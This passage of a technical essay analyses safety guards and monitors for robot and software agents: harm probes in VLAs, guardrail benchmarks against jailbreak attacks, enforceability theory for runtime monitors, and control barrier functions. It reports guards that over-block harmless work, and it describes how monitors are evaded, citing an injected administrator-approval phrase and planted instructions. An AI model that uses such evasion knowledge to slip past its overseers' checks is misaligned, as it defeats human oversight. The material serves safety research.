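They did this in two families of models, each consisting of a language model, a vision-language model built on it, and a VLA built on that. They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful instruction scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC was close to 1 in the language and vision-language models. Robot training lowered it, most for implied harm. In the family that ends in $\pi_{0.5}$, it dropped by 0.20 for implied harm and 0.03 for announced harm.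 In the family that ends in OpenVLA-OFT, it dropped by 0.27 for implied harm and 0.14 for announced harm.

The $\pi_{0.5}$ probe was worse as an alarm than these figures suggest. It flagged 12% of the implied requests and 16% of both the stated and the announced ones, and between 75% and 81% of harmful runs leaked. On announced harm, it did far worse than any of the text guards, even though it still ranked those requests well above the controls.

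The threshold explains at least part of the discrepancy. Karne and Balaji aimed for a 1% false alarm rate but had only 40 to 47 harmless examples each time, so the threshold was just above the highest-scoring one. A single harmless example with an unusually high score could therefore make it too high. They treat the probe's flag rates only as rough indications.

Much of the signal that the probes found in the language models could also come from vocabulary rather than harm, since a classifier that only counted words scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the same instructions. Vocabulary can't explain the drop, because every model received the same text. But the VLAs may still contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. Both VLAs had also been fine-tuned on LIBERO tasks, so the drop might come from this narrow training rather than from robot training in general.

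In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) told OpenVLA, the model that OpenVLA-OFT is based on, not to do certain tasks. It carried out the forbidden task in 79% of runs, about as often as it completed tasks when asked normally (78%). A probe for the robot's goal gave similar readings whether the instruction requested the task or forbade it. Such a probe might help a monitor predict what the robot is about to do, but the monitor would need another source of information about what is forbidden.

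*Beyond Behaviour* (2026) used about 1,500 videos in which a danger develops into visible harm. Activity in the VLAs' vision and language layers changed most when the harm began, while the parts that generate actions responded less. Controlling for movement and changes in appearance reduced the effect in the vision and language layers to about a third. A probe trained on this activity could therefore be partly detecting motion, and it might miss a harm that involves little visible movement, such as a burner heating under a plastic bowl.

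### Robots that look safe because they fail

Karne and Balaji ran OpenVLA-OFT on the same harmful requests for four of the five tasks. It completed none of the 420 runs in which the instruction gave a harmful reason, so it looked safe, but it also completed none of the 140 runs with a harmless reason. When the instruction stated only the task, it succeeded 19 times out of 20.

The added sentence caused the failures. OpenVLA-OFT was fine-tuned with one fixed instruction per task, so the policy had never been trained on a request that came with a reason. In further tests, the robot still completed 19 of 20 runs with 20 filler words added and all 40 runs with a harmless phrase of three or four words, so extra length alone didn't cause the failures. It failed when the addition was a harmless reason of 12 to 14 words. In the 560 failed runs, its movements were nearly the same whatever the reason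 was.

Without the controls, an evaluator would have recorded a harm rate of zero and might have concluded that the policy was refusing. More varied training would probably remove this protection, because the robot would learn to handle longer requests without learning anything about harm.

Chen and colleagues built their benchmark, HazardArena, around the same problem. Each harmful task has a harmless twin with a matching layout and required motion, and only the objects' roles differ. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the harmless task and on a stovetop in the harmful one. The danger here is clear from the instruction and the scene and doesn't depend on a hidden purpose. The benchmark's inventory covers 51 scenarios in seven hazard categories, including fire, chemicals, food and privacy.

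Four VLAs, trained only on harmless demonstrations, attempted ten pairs of tasks in simulation, with about 150 harmless and 150 harmful runs per pair. The simulator recorded whether the robot finished the task and whether it reached the brink, a position from which the outcome will soon follow if the robot carries on. The averages below weight the ten pairs equally.

| VLA | Harmless, reached the brink | Harmless, finished | Harmful, reached the brink | Harmful, finished |
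|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 66% | 36% | 61% | 33% |
| NORA | 68% | 28% | 50% | 23% |
| VLA-Adapter | 53% | 25% | 44% | 22% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 14% | 7% | 13% | 6% |

OpenVLA-OFT finished the fewest harmful tasks, but it also finished hardly any harmless ones. $\pi_0$, a predecessor of $\pi_{0.5}$, finished a third of the harmful tasks but reached the point just before harm in 61% of runs. Many of the runs that reached this point without finishing the task failed because an object slipped or the grasp was incomplete. A rate based only on finished harm counts these runs as safe, although a slightly steadier gripper would have completed them.

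As training made $\pi_0$ better at a task at an electrical outlet, the robot also did more harm. An early version of the model finished 8% of the harmless runs and 2% of the harmful ones, and the final version finished 47% and 44%.

The robots completed somewhat fewer of the harmful twins, most clearly in NORA's case. This could be a slight effect of the danger, or the robots may have struggled because they had never practised those combinations of objects. Chen and colleagues also ran $\pi_0$ on a real arm in five families of tasks, using a soft mannequin as the baby and a disconnected power strip. It completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the harmful ones, so the pattern also appears outside simulation, though they tested only one policy there, and it too had learned only from harmless examples.

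### Guards with images, rules or several models

A guard has a better chance of catching harm in HazardArena than in the test of hidden purposes, because the instruction usually names both objects. Given only text, the larger version of the vision-language judge that Chen and colleagues tested caught 92% of harmful scenes and stopped 25% of harmless ones. When it was also given the camera image, it caught 83% and stopped 14%. The judge also received a short label for the intended interaction, such as "pour", which a VLA doesn't normally output.

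The judge caught none of the harmful tasks involving property damage, which the average obscures. It allowed the robot to throw a gold ring or an identity card into the bin, presumably because nothing about the scene looks dangerous. Hand-written rules about the objects' attributes stopped every harmful task, but Chen and colleagues wrote these rules for the tasks in the test, so this result is weak evidence of how such rules would handle harms that nobody foresaw.

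*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guards on the same simulated household robot. A general-purpose language model, not a VLA, wrote the robot's plans. The test used 300 harmless instructions and 300 harmful ones that had been altered with five published attacks to get past safety checks.

The guards Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are each a single trained classifier. MADRA has several language-model agents debate the instruction. AgentSpec compares each action with fixed rules, while RoboGuard and RoboSafe use a language model to apply rules to the scene. The table gives the text-only results with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, averaged over the attacks. The last column is the share of harmful requests never stopped plus the share of harmless requests stopped. A guard that ignored its input would score 1.

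| Guard | What it checks | Harmful requests never stopped | Runs ending in harm | Harmless requests stopped | Sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42% | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | instruction | 40% | 18% | 3% | 0.43 |
| EMBGuard | instruction | 32% | 17% | 18% | 0.50 |
| MADRA | instruction | 48% | 25% | 6% | 0.54 |
| AgentSpec | each action | 80% | 32% | 4% | 0.84 |
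| RoboGuard | plan | 93% | 24% | 3% | 0.96 |
| RoboSafe | each action | 23% | 15% | 75% | 0.97 |

RoboSafe had the fewest harmful outcomes, but mostly because it stopped nearly everything. With GPT-4o as the planner, it stopped 91% of harmless requests, and the robot finished 11% of its harmless tasks, compared with 65% without a guard. Blocking most requests at random would have produced nearly the same error rates on harmful and harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which simply reads the instruction, separated harmful from harmless requests best, but it let 40% of the harmful ones through.

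Harm fell by 18 percentage points with RoboGuard, even though it stepped in on only about 7% of the harmful requests. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to RoboGuard's ability to send a plan back for rewriting. That can explain the whole drop only if they didn't count RoboGuard as stepping in when a plan passed after a rewrite.

The harm column is closer to an independent check of outcomes than a leak rate is. When an instruction had a defined harmful end state, the simulator compared that state with where the objects ended up. For the other instructions, GPT-4o judged the record of actions. For most guards, fewer runs ended in harm than got past the guard, partly because the robot often failed to carry out its plan. A more capable robot would cause harm in more of the runs that the guards missed.

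Camera images made the two classifiers worse. At the instruction stage with the DeepSeek planner, adding an image raised EMBGuard's misses from 32% to 65% and Llama Guard 3 Vision's from 40% to 55%. False blocks fell by less than misses rose. For the check on EMBGuard's plans with GPT-4o, the sum of the error rates rose from 0.69 to 0.86. In HazardArena, the image slightly lowered the larger judge's sum, from 0.33 to 0.31.

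A guard can always ignore an image, so adding one can't raise the lowest achievable error. The extra misses come from how these guards use the image. Wang and colleagues suggest that an ordinary household scene makes the guards less sensitive to warning signs in the text. If so, a robot maker can't assume that connecting the camera to an existing guard will improve safety.

The guards' delay varied even more than their accuracy. On harmless tasks with the GPT-4o planner, AgentSpec's rule matching took almost no time, and the trained classifiers took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task. RoboGuard took 7.6 seconds, MADRA 9.7 and RoboSafe 22.8. Chen and colleagues' larger judge needed about three seconds for each verdict, which is far too slow to check every motor command.

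The stage at which a guard checks also matters. A guard that checks the instruction can stop a request almost at once, while one that checks the plan has to wait for the planner to finish. AgentSpec and RoboSafe check one action at a time, so the robot may already have carried out the first part of the plan before they find something to stop.

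## Can every step be permitted and the whole still be harmful?

A robot clears the counter and puts a bowl into the microwave with a metal fork still in it. Later someone asks it to heat the bowl, and it presses start. Metal in a running microwave can spark and start a fire. Suppose a filter judges each act from only the command and the current camera image. Putting a bowl into a microwave that is off does no harm, so the filter permits it. When the robot presses start, the door is closed, so the command and image are the same as they would be if the bowl held only soup, and the filter can't tell the dangerous case from the harmless one.

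The information was available earlier, though, and a filter with memory can keep it. It has to store only one fact:

| Stored fact | Metal goes in | Metal comes out | Robot presses start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No metal inside | store "metal inside" | no change | permit |
| Metal inside | no change | store "no metal inside" | block |

If several metal objects can go in, the filter needs to keep count of them. Some wrappers, such as RoboSafe, already keep a record of earlier actions, and ProbGuard estimates the chance that a run will become unsafe later.

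Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, calls such a device a security automaton. In his example, the automaton forbids a program to send messages once it has read a file. He warns that the automaton depends on recognising the relevant events. A program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and the designer has to find them all. Similarly, the fork could be under a napkin, or a person could put it in while the robot is in another room. In either case, a record of the robot's own actions would still read "no metal inside".

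A designer could also ban metal from the microwave at all times. The filter needs no memory to enforce this ban if it can detect the fork as it goes in. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, as Schneider points out, but it may stop harmless runs. For example, this ban would stop a robot from storing a steel bowl in a microwave that nobody is about to use.

### Harm without a forbidden act

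Suppose the robot lights the stove, cooks an egg, serves it and never turns the stove off. Everything the robot did is a normal part of cooking. The harm comes from its failure to turn the stove off, which a list of forbidden acts doesn't cover, no matter how many past actions the filter records.

Computer scientists describe the difference with two kinds of rule. Let $\sigma$ be a run, $\sigma[..i]$ its first $i$ steps, and $\Gamma$ the set of runs that the rule allows. The rule is a safety property if every breach shows in some finite beginning of the run:

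$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\; \forall \tau:\;\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma.$$

Every violation of a safety property includes a step after which no continuation $\tau$ can undo the violation. The rule against starting a microwave with metal inside is a safety property, because the robot breaks it as soon as it presses start, and nothing it does afterward can change that.

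A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, and any finite beginning of a run can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. An example is "Whenever the robot lights the stove, it later turns it off." Even if the stove has been on for ten hours, the robot could still turn it off, so no finite part of the run proves that the robot broke the rule. The terminology is confusing here because this rule concerns safety in the ordinary sense.

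Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can base its decision only on the steps so far. If the rule is that a robot must turn off any stove it lights, a run might end just after the robot lights the stove, perhaps because the battery fails, and the stove stays on. The monitor can prevent this only by halting the robot before it lights the stove, which also stops every run in which the robot would have turned the stove off in time. It can't stop only the bad runs, because the good and bad runs are identical up to the point where it has to decide.

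If a monitor that can only halt a run rejects the beginning of one, it must also reject every continuation, since the run might have ended there. It must also reject each bad run after a finite number of steps. Rules that judge each run by itself and meet both conditions are safety properties, so the monitor can't enforce any other kind of rule exactly. It can still enforce the stove rule by enforcing a stricter one, such as "never light the stove", but then the robot can't cook an egg.

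### Deadlines and inserted actions

A rule that something must happen becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. For example, if the stove must be off within 30 minutes of being lit, a burner that is still lit after 30 minutes breaks the rule, and nothing the robot does later can undo that.

But Schneider's theorem doesn't imply that a halting monitor can enforce every safety property. His counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can halt the program, but time keeps passing and the wait can still exceed the limit. In the kitchen example, the robot may be standing still in another room when the 30 minutes run out, so the wrapper has no command to block, and switching the robot off would leave the burner lit.

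Schneider notes that if the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it reaches the limit. For a robot, this would satisfy the rule without preventing harm, because a wrapper could freeze the robot one command before the limit and leave the gas burning.

Basin and colleagues (2012) later refined Schneider's setting. *What Can Be Enforced?* credits them with separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. Much of what matters around a robot is in the second group, including time passing, a pan getting hotter and a child walking into the kitchen.

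A deadline is still worth having because it lets the wrapper log a violation at minute 30 and alert somebody, even though the wrapper hasn't prevented the failure. Without a deadline, a wrapper that only checks for breaches has nothing to record, even if the stove burns all night.

To prevent it, the wrapper has to act. *More Enforceable Security Policies*, by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, describes monitors, modeled as automata, that can insert actions into the stream or suppress an action without terminating the program. Edit automata, which can do both, enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. At minute 29, such a monitor could itself send the command to turn off the stove.

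In software, inserting an action is usually a function call. For a robot, it may be about as simple if the gas valve is motorised and only needs a signal. Otherwise, the robot has to return to the kitchen, find the knob and turn it, and each of these movements can fail or hurt someone. $\pi_{0.5}$ rarely failed in Karne and Balaji's kitchen scene, but the VLAs in the HazardArena tests failed most of their harmless tasks.

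Suppression helps with some rules that require a later act. If every payment needs a later confirmation, an edit automaton can hold back the payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both. This would not work for the stove, because a monitor that held back "light the stove" until it received "turn off the stove" would release the two commands together, and the egg would not cook.

### What a blocking wrapper with memory can enforce

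*What Can Be Enforced?* studies wrappers that must decide before an agent takes an action that can't be undone, such as sending email or transferring money. The wrapper can allow the action, block it or substitute another. The paper requires the wrapper to be sound, meaning that no sequence of permitted actions ever breaks the policy, whatever the agent proposes. The wrapper must also be transparent, meaning that it changes nothing if the agent proposes only a compliant sequence.

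A wrapper that can look up every relevant fact without error can meet both demands if and only if the policy is a safety property and the wrapper's memory is sufficient to recognise every beginning of a run that is still acceptable. The "if" direction is easier to prove, because the wrapper only has to track the run and refuse any step that would take it outside the acceptable beginnings.

The other half concerns a bad run that could still have turned out well from any point, such as a stove that burns forever. At minute 1 the robot might still turn the stove off, so a transparent wrapper must leave the run alone. The same holds at every later minute, so the wrapper permits the whole run and isn't sound. Randomising the decision doesn't solve this, and neither does substituting actions if the wrapper must still be both sound and transparent. A wrapper can turn the stove off at minute 29 only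 if the designer accepts that it will sometimes cut short a run that would have ended well.

The theorem also assumes that blocking an action has no effect on the world, so blocking is always a safe default. This is reasonable when the blocked action is sending an email. But a robot that stops moving while it pours from a kettle keeps pouring, and one that stops beside a lit stove leaves it lit. Some safety properties that are enforceable according to the theorem therefore can't be enforced on a robot by refusing commands. Before it permits an action, a robot wrapper has to make sure that a safe next action will remain available, which control engineers call recursive feasibility.

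If a mistake in a rule makes its forbidden state unreachable, the rule's log stays empty whatever the robot does. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves that no program can correctly check every rule for this mistake before deployment if the rule language includes two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computation, so checking whether a forbidden state is reachable would require solving the halting problem.

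A narrower language avoids this. The paper shows that the question is decidable if counters only go up, each counter belongs to one item or person, and rules compare a counter only with a fixed number. The problem is then in PSPACE, so answering it can still be slow. The rule "Give each person at most four tablets a day" meets these conditions if each person has a separate counter for each day and a trusted clock supplies the date.

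The number of forks in a microwave can go down as well as up, so this language can't express a count of them. But a microwave holds a limited number of forks, and a rule with a few counters that each have a maximum has finitely many states, which a program can search. In the broader language, only analyzing rules in advance is undecidable. Checking a proposed action against the current counts is quick in either language.

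### Imperfect facts and repeated decisions

A robot's information is rarely free of error. For a single uncertain decision, *What Can Be Enforced?* gives the lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate, in addition to the limit on the sum of misses and false blocks. The wrapper achieves this rate by first blocking the inputs that are most common in harmful cases relative to harmless ones. The wrapper in the kettle example with a camera followed this rule. Once it blocked every pour with a visible hand, it could catch more harmful pours only by also blocking harmless ones.

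Small miss rates add up over a run. If each of $H$ steps is harmful with probability $v$, and the wrapper independently misses a share $m$ of harmful steps, the chance that at least one harmful step gets through is $1 - (1 - vm)^H$. With 20 steps, $v = 0.1$ and $m = 0.05$, that chance is 9.5%. If an attacker makes every step harmful, it rises to 64%.

A designer can hold the risk for the whole run to 5%, without assuming the steps are independent, by limiting the miss rate at each of the 20 steps to 0.25%. A 0.25% limit requires at least 399 held-out hazards, by the same arithmetic that requires 19 for a 5% limit. Calibrating on whole runs avoids dividing the 5% by 20, but entire recorded runs must then resemble entire future runs.

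The paper tried such calibration on 23 language-model judges, using 97 ordinary instructions and 35 harmful ones for software agents. With a target of 5% misses, every judge's threshold blocked everything. The sample size alone could explain this, because half of the 35 harmful instructions is fewer than the 19 that a 5% target requires. With a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of harmful items but blocked 78% of harmless ones.

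These guarantees also assume that nobody tampers with the judge's input. In the paper's tests, adding a short phrase claiming an administrator's approval raised the miss rate at a fixed threshold by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

### Why old logs may mislead

A robot maker might test a new wrapper on recorded runs and find that it would have blocked every harmful act, but the test doesn't show what the robot would have done after being blocked. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves this with two systems, which could be two kitchen robots.

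Both robots try to heat a bowl in the microwave, and in 10% of cases the bowl contains metal that the wrapper can't detect. If the wrapper permits the act, neither robot does anything harmful afterwards, so their logs look the same when nothing is blocked. If the wrapper blocks it, one robot stops. The other tries a different way to heat the food, which is harmful half the time, and the wrapper can't detect when.

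A wrapper that must prevent all harm has to block the first act of both robots. It can leave the first robot alone after that, but it must also block the second robot's new attempt. On average, it blocks 0.9 harmless acts for the first robot and 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 for the second. The two robots' old logs are identical, so no analysis of them can determine which figure applies.

If a designer knows how the agent responds to being blocked, the best policy can be computed. Let $p$ be the probability that the proposed act is harmful, $w$ the cost of blocking a harmless act and $\lambda$ the weight on harm. Let $\Gamma_t$ be the expected future cost after blocking minus the expected future cost after allowing. The wrapper should block when

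$$\lambda p - w(1 - p) \;\ge\; \Gamma_t.$$

When $\Gamma_t = 0$, this is an ordinary threshold on $p$. If blocking tends to provoke something worse, $\Gamma_t$ is positive and the wrapper should be slower to block. In a small model of an agent that retries, with the risk limited to 5%, the best policy with full memory had a loss of 0.551, compared with 0.863 for the best policy that used only the current score and the time, and 1.137 for the best fixed threshold.

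The paper also reports rerunning a software agent with a wrapper in place, with 949 runs per condition. Without a wrapper, planted instructions succeeded in 45 runs. A strict wrapper reduced this to 4, but it stopped 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. A more permissive wrapper stopped 12% of calls, but planted instructions still succeeded in 30 runs, which isn't a statistically reliable improvement over having no wrapper.

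In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict wrapper, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the permissive wrapper, 29 succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. The paper takes the attacks that succeeded only with a wrapper as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next. Random variation between runs would also produce some of these cases, so this is proof only if the agent would otherwise have repeated its behaviour exactly. The proof about identical logs doesn't depend on these reruns.

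### How often do agents leave out a necessary act?

In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured omissions in coding agents. They use the term "obligation" for a safety-critical act that the agent still has to perform. For example, an agent may use a secret key legitimately and then fail to delete its copy.

They looked at programming tasks in which the agent's code worked, and had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the safety failures. With the model GLM-5.3, 57% of runs contained an unfulfilled obligation and 30% contained a forbidden action, though a run could have both. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 46% and 34%.

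The distinction is less clear in code than in a kitchen. One agent added a "remember me" option to a login page but didn't add a check that old sessions had expired. Feng and colleagues count this as an omission, though it could equally count as the act of writing an insecure login. These percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a robot would forget a stove.

The more useful result for robots is how poorly guards detected unfulfilled obligations. Feng and colleagues assembled 240 recorded runs, half of which had unfulfilled obligations, and two software engineers corrected the labels. Of 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8 found the most of these obligations, at 49%. No model listed them completely and correctly in more than 10% of the runs that had any. Qwen3Guard, one of the guards that Karne and Balaji had tested on robot instructions, found 6%, and Llama Guard 3 found none,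 though neither was built for this task.

Obligations were also easier to miss in long runs. Across five of the models, the share of obligations found fell from 43% when at most four actions followed the first obligation to 25% when more than sixteen did. This is a concern for a robot that lights a stove early in a long series of chores and must later turn it off.

Feng and colleagues got better results by training an 8-billion-parameter model on 40,000 synthetic examples. It found 58% of the obligations but raised a false alarm on 11% of the clean runs. They then had the model advise a coding agent the first time the agent tried to finish each task. The share of 186 tasks with working and safe code rose from 6.5% to 15.1%, while a plain reminder to recheck for safety problems raised it only to 8.1%. These shares come from tests of the finished code, so they don't depend on the model's own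 judgement.

A robot could run a similar check before it reports that it is done. The check would catch a stove left on if the robot reports soon after cooking and can still reach the knob. It would come too late if the pan caught fire during the next chore.

### Risks that arise during household tasks

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested omissions in household tasks, using 161 simulated scenarios with 388 risks. A vision-language model plans each task one action at a time, choosing from 18 ready-made skills such as opening a cabinet, and gets new images after each action.

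Each risk has a triggering step and a safety condition. In 24% of cases, the robot must meet the condition before the triggering step, for instance by wiping a dirty plate before putting an apple on it. In the other 76%, it must meet the condition afterwards, for instance by turning off the stove. A check of the final scene can miss the first kind of failure. If the robot puts the apple on the dirty plate and then wipes the plate, the final scene shows a clean plate even though the apple has touched the dirt.

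The table gives results for four of the 16 models. The prompt contained only a general reminder to consider hazards, except in the last column, where it listed the exact safety conditions.

| Model | Task completed | Completed safely | Precautions taken before a risky step | Necessary acts done afterwards | Completed safely when told the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% | 67.5% |
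| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% | 58.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 38.8% | 23.5% | 82.4% | 66.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 71.4% | 32.3% | 18.3% | 81.8% | 42.2% |

The models usually turned things off but mostly failed to take precautions. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the remaining steps from the list of its past actions, while precautions depend more on detecting something in the current scene. For GPT-4o, the published rates imply that precautions made up about 31% of the conditions that applied and about two thirds of those it failed to meet.

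A wrapper can enforce a precaution by blocking actions. For example, it can keep the apple off the plate until the plate is clean. In these tests, a wrapper that could only block might have prevented most of GPT-4o's failures, provided that it had the right rule and could detect the stain. If the robot left a stove on, that wrapper could only keep the task from being marked as finished.

When asked to list the risks before planning, the models met 9.3 percentage points more of the conditions on average but completed 9.4 points fewer tasks. GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 81.3% to 53.8%, while its rate of safe completion stayed at 33.8%. Telling the models the exact conditions worked much better, but a household robot won't be given them in advance. The improvement suggests that the models had more trouble noticing the risks than acting on them.

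All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The simulated homes also had no people, so the benchmark doesn't include risks created by a person's actions rather than the robot's, such as someone moving a towel towards the burner.

### Robots that are safe only on their own

Harm can also come from combining systems that each pass a check. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this for sets of capabilities, meaning things a system can do. Under a rule such as $\{u_1, u_2\} \to f$, a system with both $u_1$ and $u_2$ can also do $f$. The closure $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ contains the capabilities in $A$ and everything the rules let the system reach from them. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

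The proof needs only this one rule, with $f$ forbidden. Then

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}.$$

Two capabilities can be safe separately but unsafe together. Suppose one robot can unlock the medicine cabinet but can't leave the bathroom, while another can carry things from the bathroom to a child's room but can't open the cabinet. They can get medicine to the child only by working together. This couldn't happen if every rule had a single prerequisite, because one of the robots could already reach anything the pair could reach.

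Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old and that security researchers have long studied attacks that combine privileges. The proof shows that approving each robot separately doesn't guarantee that a group is safe. It doesn't show that any particular group is unsafe or that checking a group is impossible. With a complete list of rules, a program can quickly compute the closure of the combined set. Writing that list is hard for a household because someone has to think of the cabinet and the child's room together.

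The theorem also doesn't account for order or time. In Spera's framework, a capability stays available once gained, whereas a robot can take the fork out of the microwave before pressing start. So the theorem doesn't establish that a sequence of permitted steps can be harmful, though the microwave example does.

Another theorem in the paper, that adding capabilities brings diminishing gains, fails on the paper's own three-element example. Adding $u_2$ to an empty set gains one capability, but adding it to $\{u_1\}$ gains two. The non-compositionality proof doesn't rely on that theorem. Spera also reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded software-agent runs contained a step with several joint prerequisites. This suggests such dependencies are common in software, but the figure isn't a rate of harm, and none of the runs came from robots.

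Schneider's result on combining monitors is consistent with this. If several monitors watch the same program, together they enforce all of their rules, but a joint harm may break none of those rules. A monitor on the first robot can enforce "stay in the bathroom" and a monitor on the second can enforce "don't open the cabinet", and both logs stay empty while the second robot carries off a medicine bottle that the first has set on the shelf. To prevent this, some wrapper needs to observe both robots and have a rule about medicine reaching the child.

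## Why can a motion filter with a mathematical proof still permit a collision?

Before a wrapper permits a movement, it must ensure that the robot will still have a safe next move. To do this, many motion filters rely on a theorem that a robot that starts inside a safe set of states never leaves it. The theorem is correct, but it holds only under certain conditions, some of which are hard to check on a real machine.

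Control engineers often describe a robot's motion by

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u,$$

where $x$ is the state (for example, position and speed), $u$ is the command, $f$ describes how the state changes without any command, and $g$ describes the effect of the command. As in AEGIS, the filter for VLAs, a smooth function $h$ is zero or positive inside the safe set $\mathcal{C}$ and negative outside it.

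*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the theorem back to the mathematician Nagumo, who proved in the 1940s that a system without commands stays in such a set exactly when $h$ never falls at the edge, so that $\dot h \ge 0$ wherever $h = 0$. A filter that enforced only this condition wouldn't intervene until the robot reached the edge. AEGIS enforces $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$ everywhere in the set, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. If $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, the condition implies that $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$, so $h$ can shrink towards zero but can't cross it. For example, if $h$ starts at 2 m and $\gamma$ is 1 per second, $h$ is at least about 0.74 m after one second and 0.27 m after two.

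The function $h$ is a control barrier function if every state has at least one available command that meets this condition. Since $\dot h$ depends linearly on $u$, the filter can find the qualifying command closest to the policy's by solving a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

According to the theorem, any sufficiently smooth controller that always uses permitted commands keeps the robot in $\mathcal{C}$. If noise pushes the robot slightly outside, the permitted commands bring it back. Ames and colleagues give a converse for closed and bounded sets. If any controller can keep the robot in such a set, then $h$ is a control barrier function there, so the condition doesn't exclude any of these sets that could be kept safe.

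The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- The robot starts inside the safe set.
- The equations for $f$ and $g$ describe the real robot, including its friction and its load.
- The filter has the true state $x$.
- In every state, the motors can deliver at least one permitted command.
- The slope of $h$ isn't zero at the edge of the set.
- The command doesn't change too abruptly with the state (a condition called Lipschitz continuity), so the equations of motion have a single solution.
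- The filter acts continuously.

No digital controller meets the last assumption exactly. At AEGIS's rate of 20 commands a second, a robot moving at 3 m/s travels 15 cm between commands, which is three times a safety margin of 5 cm.

### A cart that can't stop in time

A cart is 3 m from a wall and moving towards it at 3 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by at most 1 m/s². Suppose the designer uses the distance to the wall as the barrier function, $h = d$, and chooses $\alpha(h) = h$. The distance falls at the cart's speed $v$, so the condition becomes

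$$v \le (1 \text{ per second}) \times d.$$

The cart just passes this check, since 3 is not more than 3. But to stop from 3 m/s it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{3^2}{2 \times 1} = 4.5 \text{ m}.$$

Even with full braking, the cart hits the wall after 1.27 seconds at 1.73 m/s. To keep following the rule, it would have to start by braking at 3 m/s², three times its maximum.

A better barrier function subtracts the stopping distance:

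$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a} = 3 - 4.5 = -1.5 \text{ m}.$$

The negative value means the cart is already outside the safe set, and no command can stop it before it hits the wall. At 3 m/s, it had to start braking at least 4.5 m from the wall. From 3 m away, it could have stopped in time only if it was moving at 2.45 m/s or slower.

This function also meets the assumption about available commands. If $u$ is the cart's acceleration, negative when it brakes, then $\dot h = -v(1 + u/a)$. Full braking gives $\dot h = 0$, which the condition allows everywhere in the safe set, so the filter always has at least one permitted command. With $\gamma = 1$ per second, the condition becomes $u \le a(\gamma h/v - 1)$, and a cart moving at 3 m/s gets these limits:

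| Distance to the wall | $h$ | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5.5 m | speeding up by at most 0.83 m/s² |
| 6 m | 1.5 m | braking by at least 0.5 m/s² |
| 4.5 m | 0 m | full braking only |

The result still depends on an accurate value of $a$. If the floor is wet and the brakes deliver 0.8 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², a cart that starts braking 4.5 m from the wall hits it at 1.34 m/s.

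Whether the naive rule fails without a logged violation depends on what the wrapper measures. If the wrapper compares the cart's actual speed with the distance, the cart breaks the rule by the next check, even under full braking. With 20 checks a second, the wrapper logs a violation about 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to prevent it. If the wrapper checks only the speed that the policy requests, and the policy always requests the highest speed the rule allows, every request passes unchanged. The requested speed falls faster than the cart can slow down, even under full braking, so the cart hits the wall with no violation in the log.

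### Candidate and valid barrier functions

The naive function $h = d$ is a candidate barrier function, in the terminology of *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026). A candidate is any smooth function that is zero or positive only in states that are safe at that moment, such as states where the robot isn't touching anything. It becomes a valid barrier function only when someone shows that every state where it is zero or positive has a permitted command within the robot's real limits.

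Kim, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, argues that engineers often skip this step and apply the theorem to a candidate. The guarantee then means only that the robot is safe if some controller can keep it safe, which is true of every robot, including one about to crash.

If the cart's naive rule is written as $v \le k\,d$, following it at the limit takes braking of $k v$, which the brakes can deliver as long as $k v \le 1$ m/s². The designer can therefore make the rule valid by keeping $k = 1$ per second and capping the speed at 1 m/s, or by reducing $k$ to one third and allowing 3 m/s. The second option keeps the cart farther from the wall than necessary, because at 3 m/s it must stay 9 m away, twice its stopping distance. Kim describes the same trade-off in general. A steep $\alpha$ lets the robot approach quickly but then requires hard braking, while a shallow one can prevent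 it from moving near obstacles at all.

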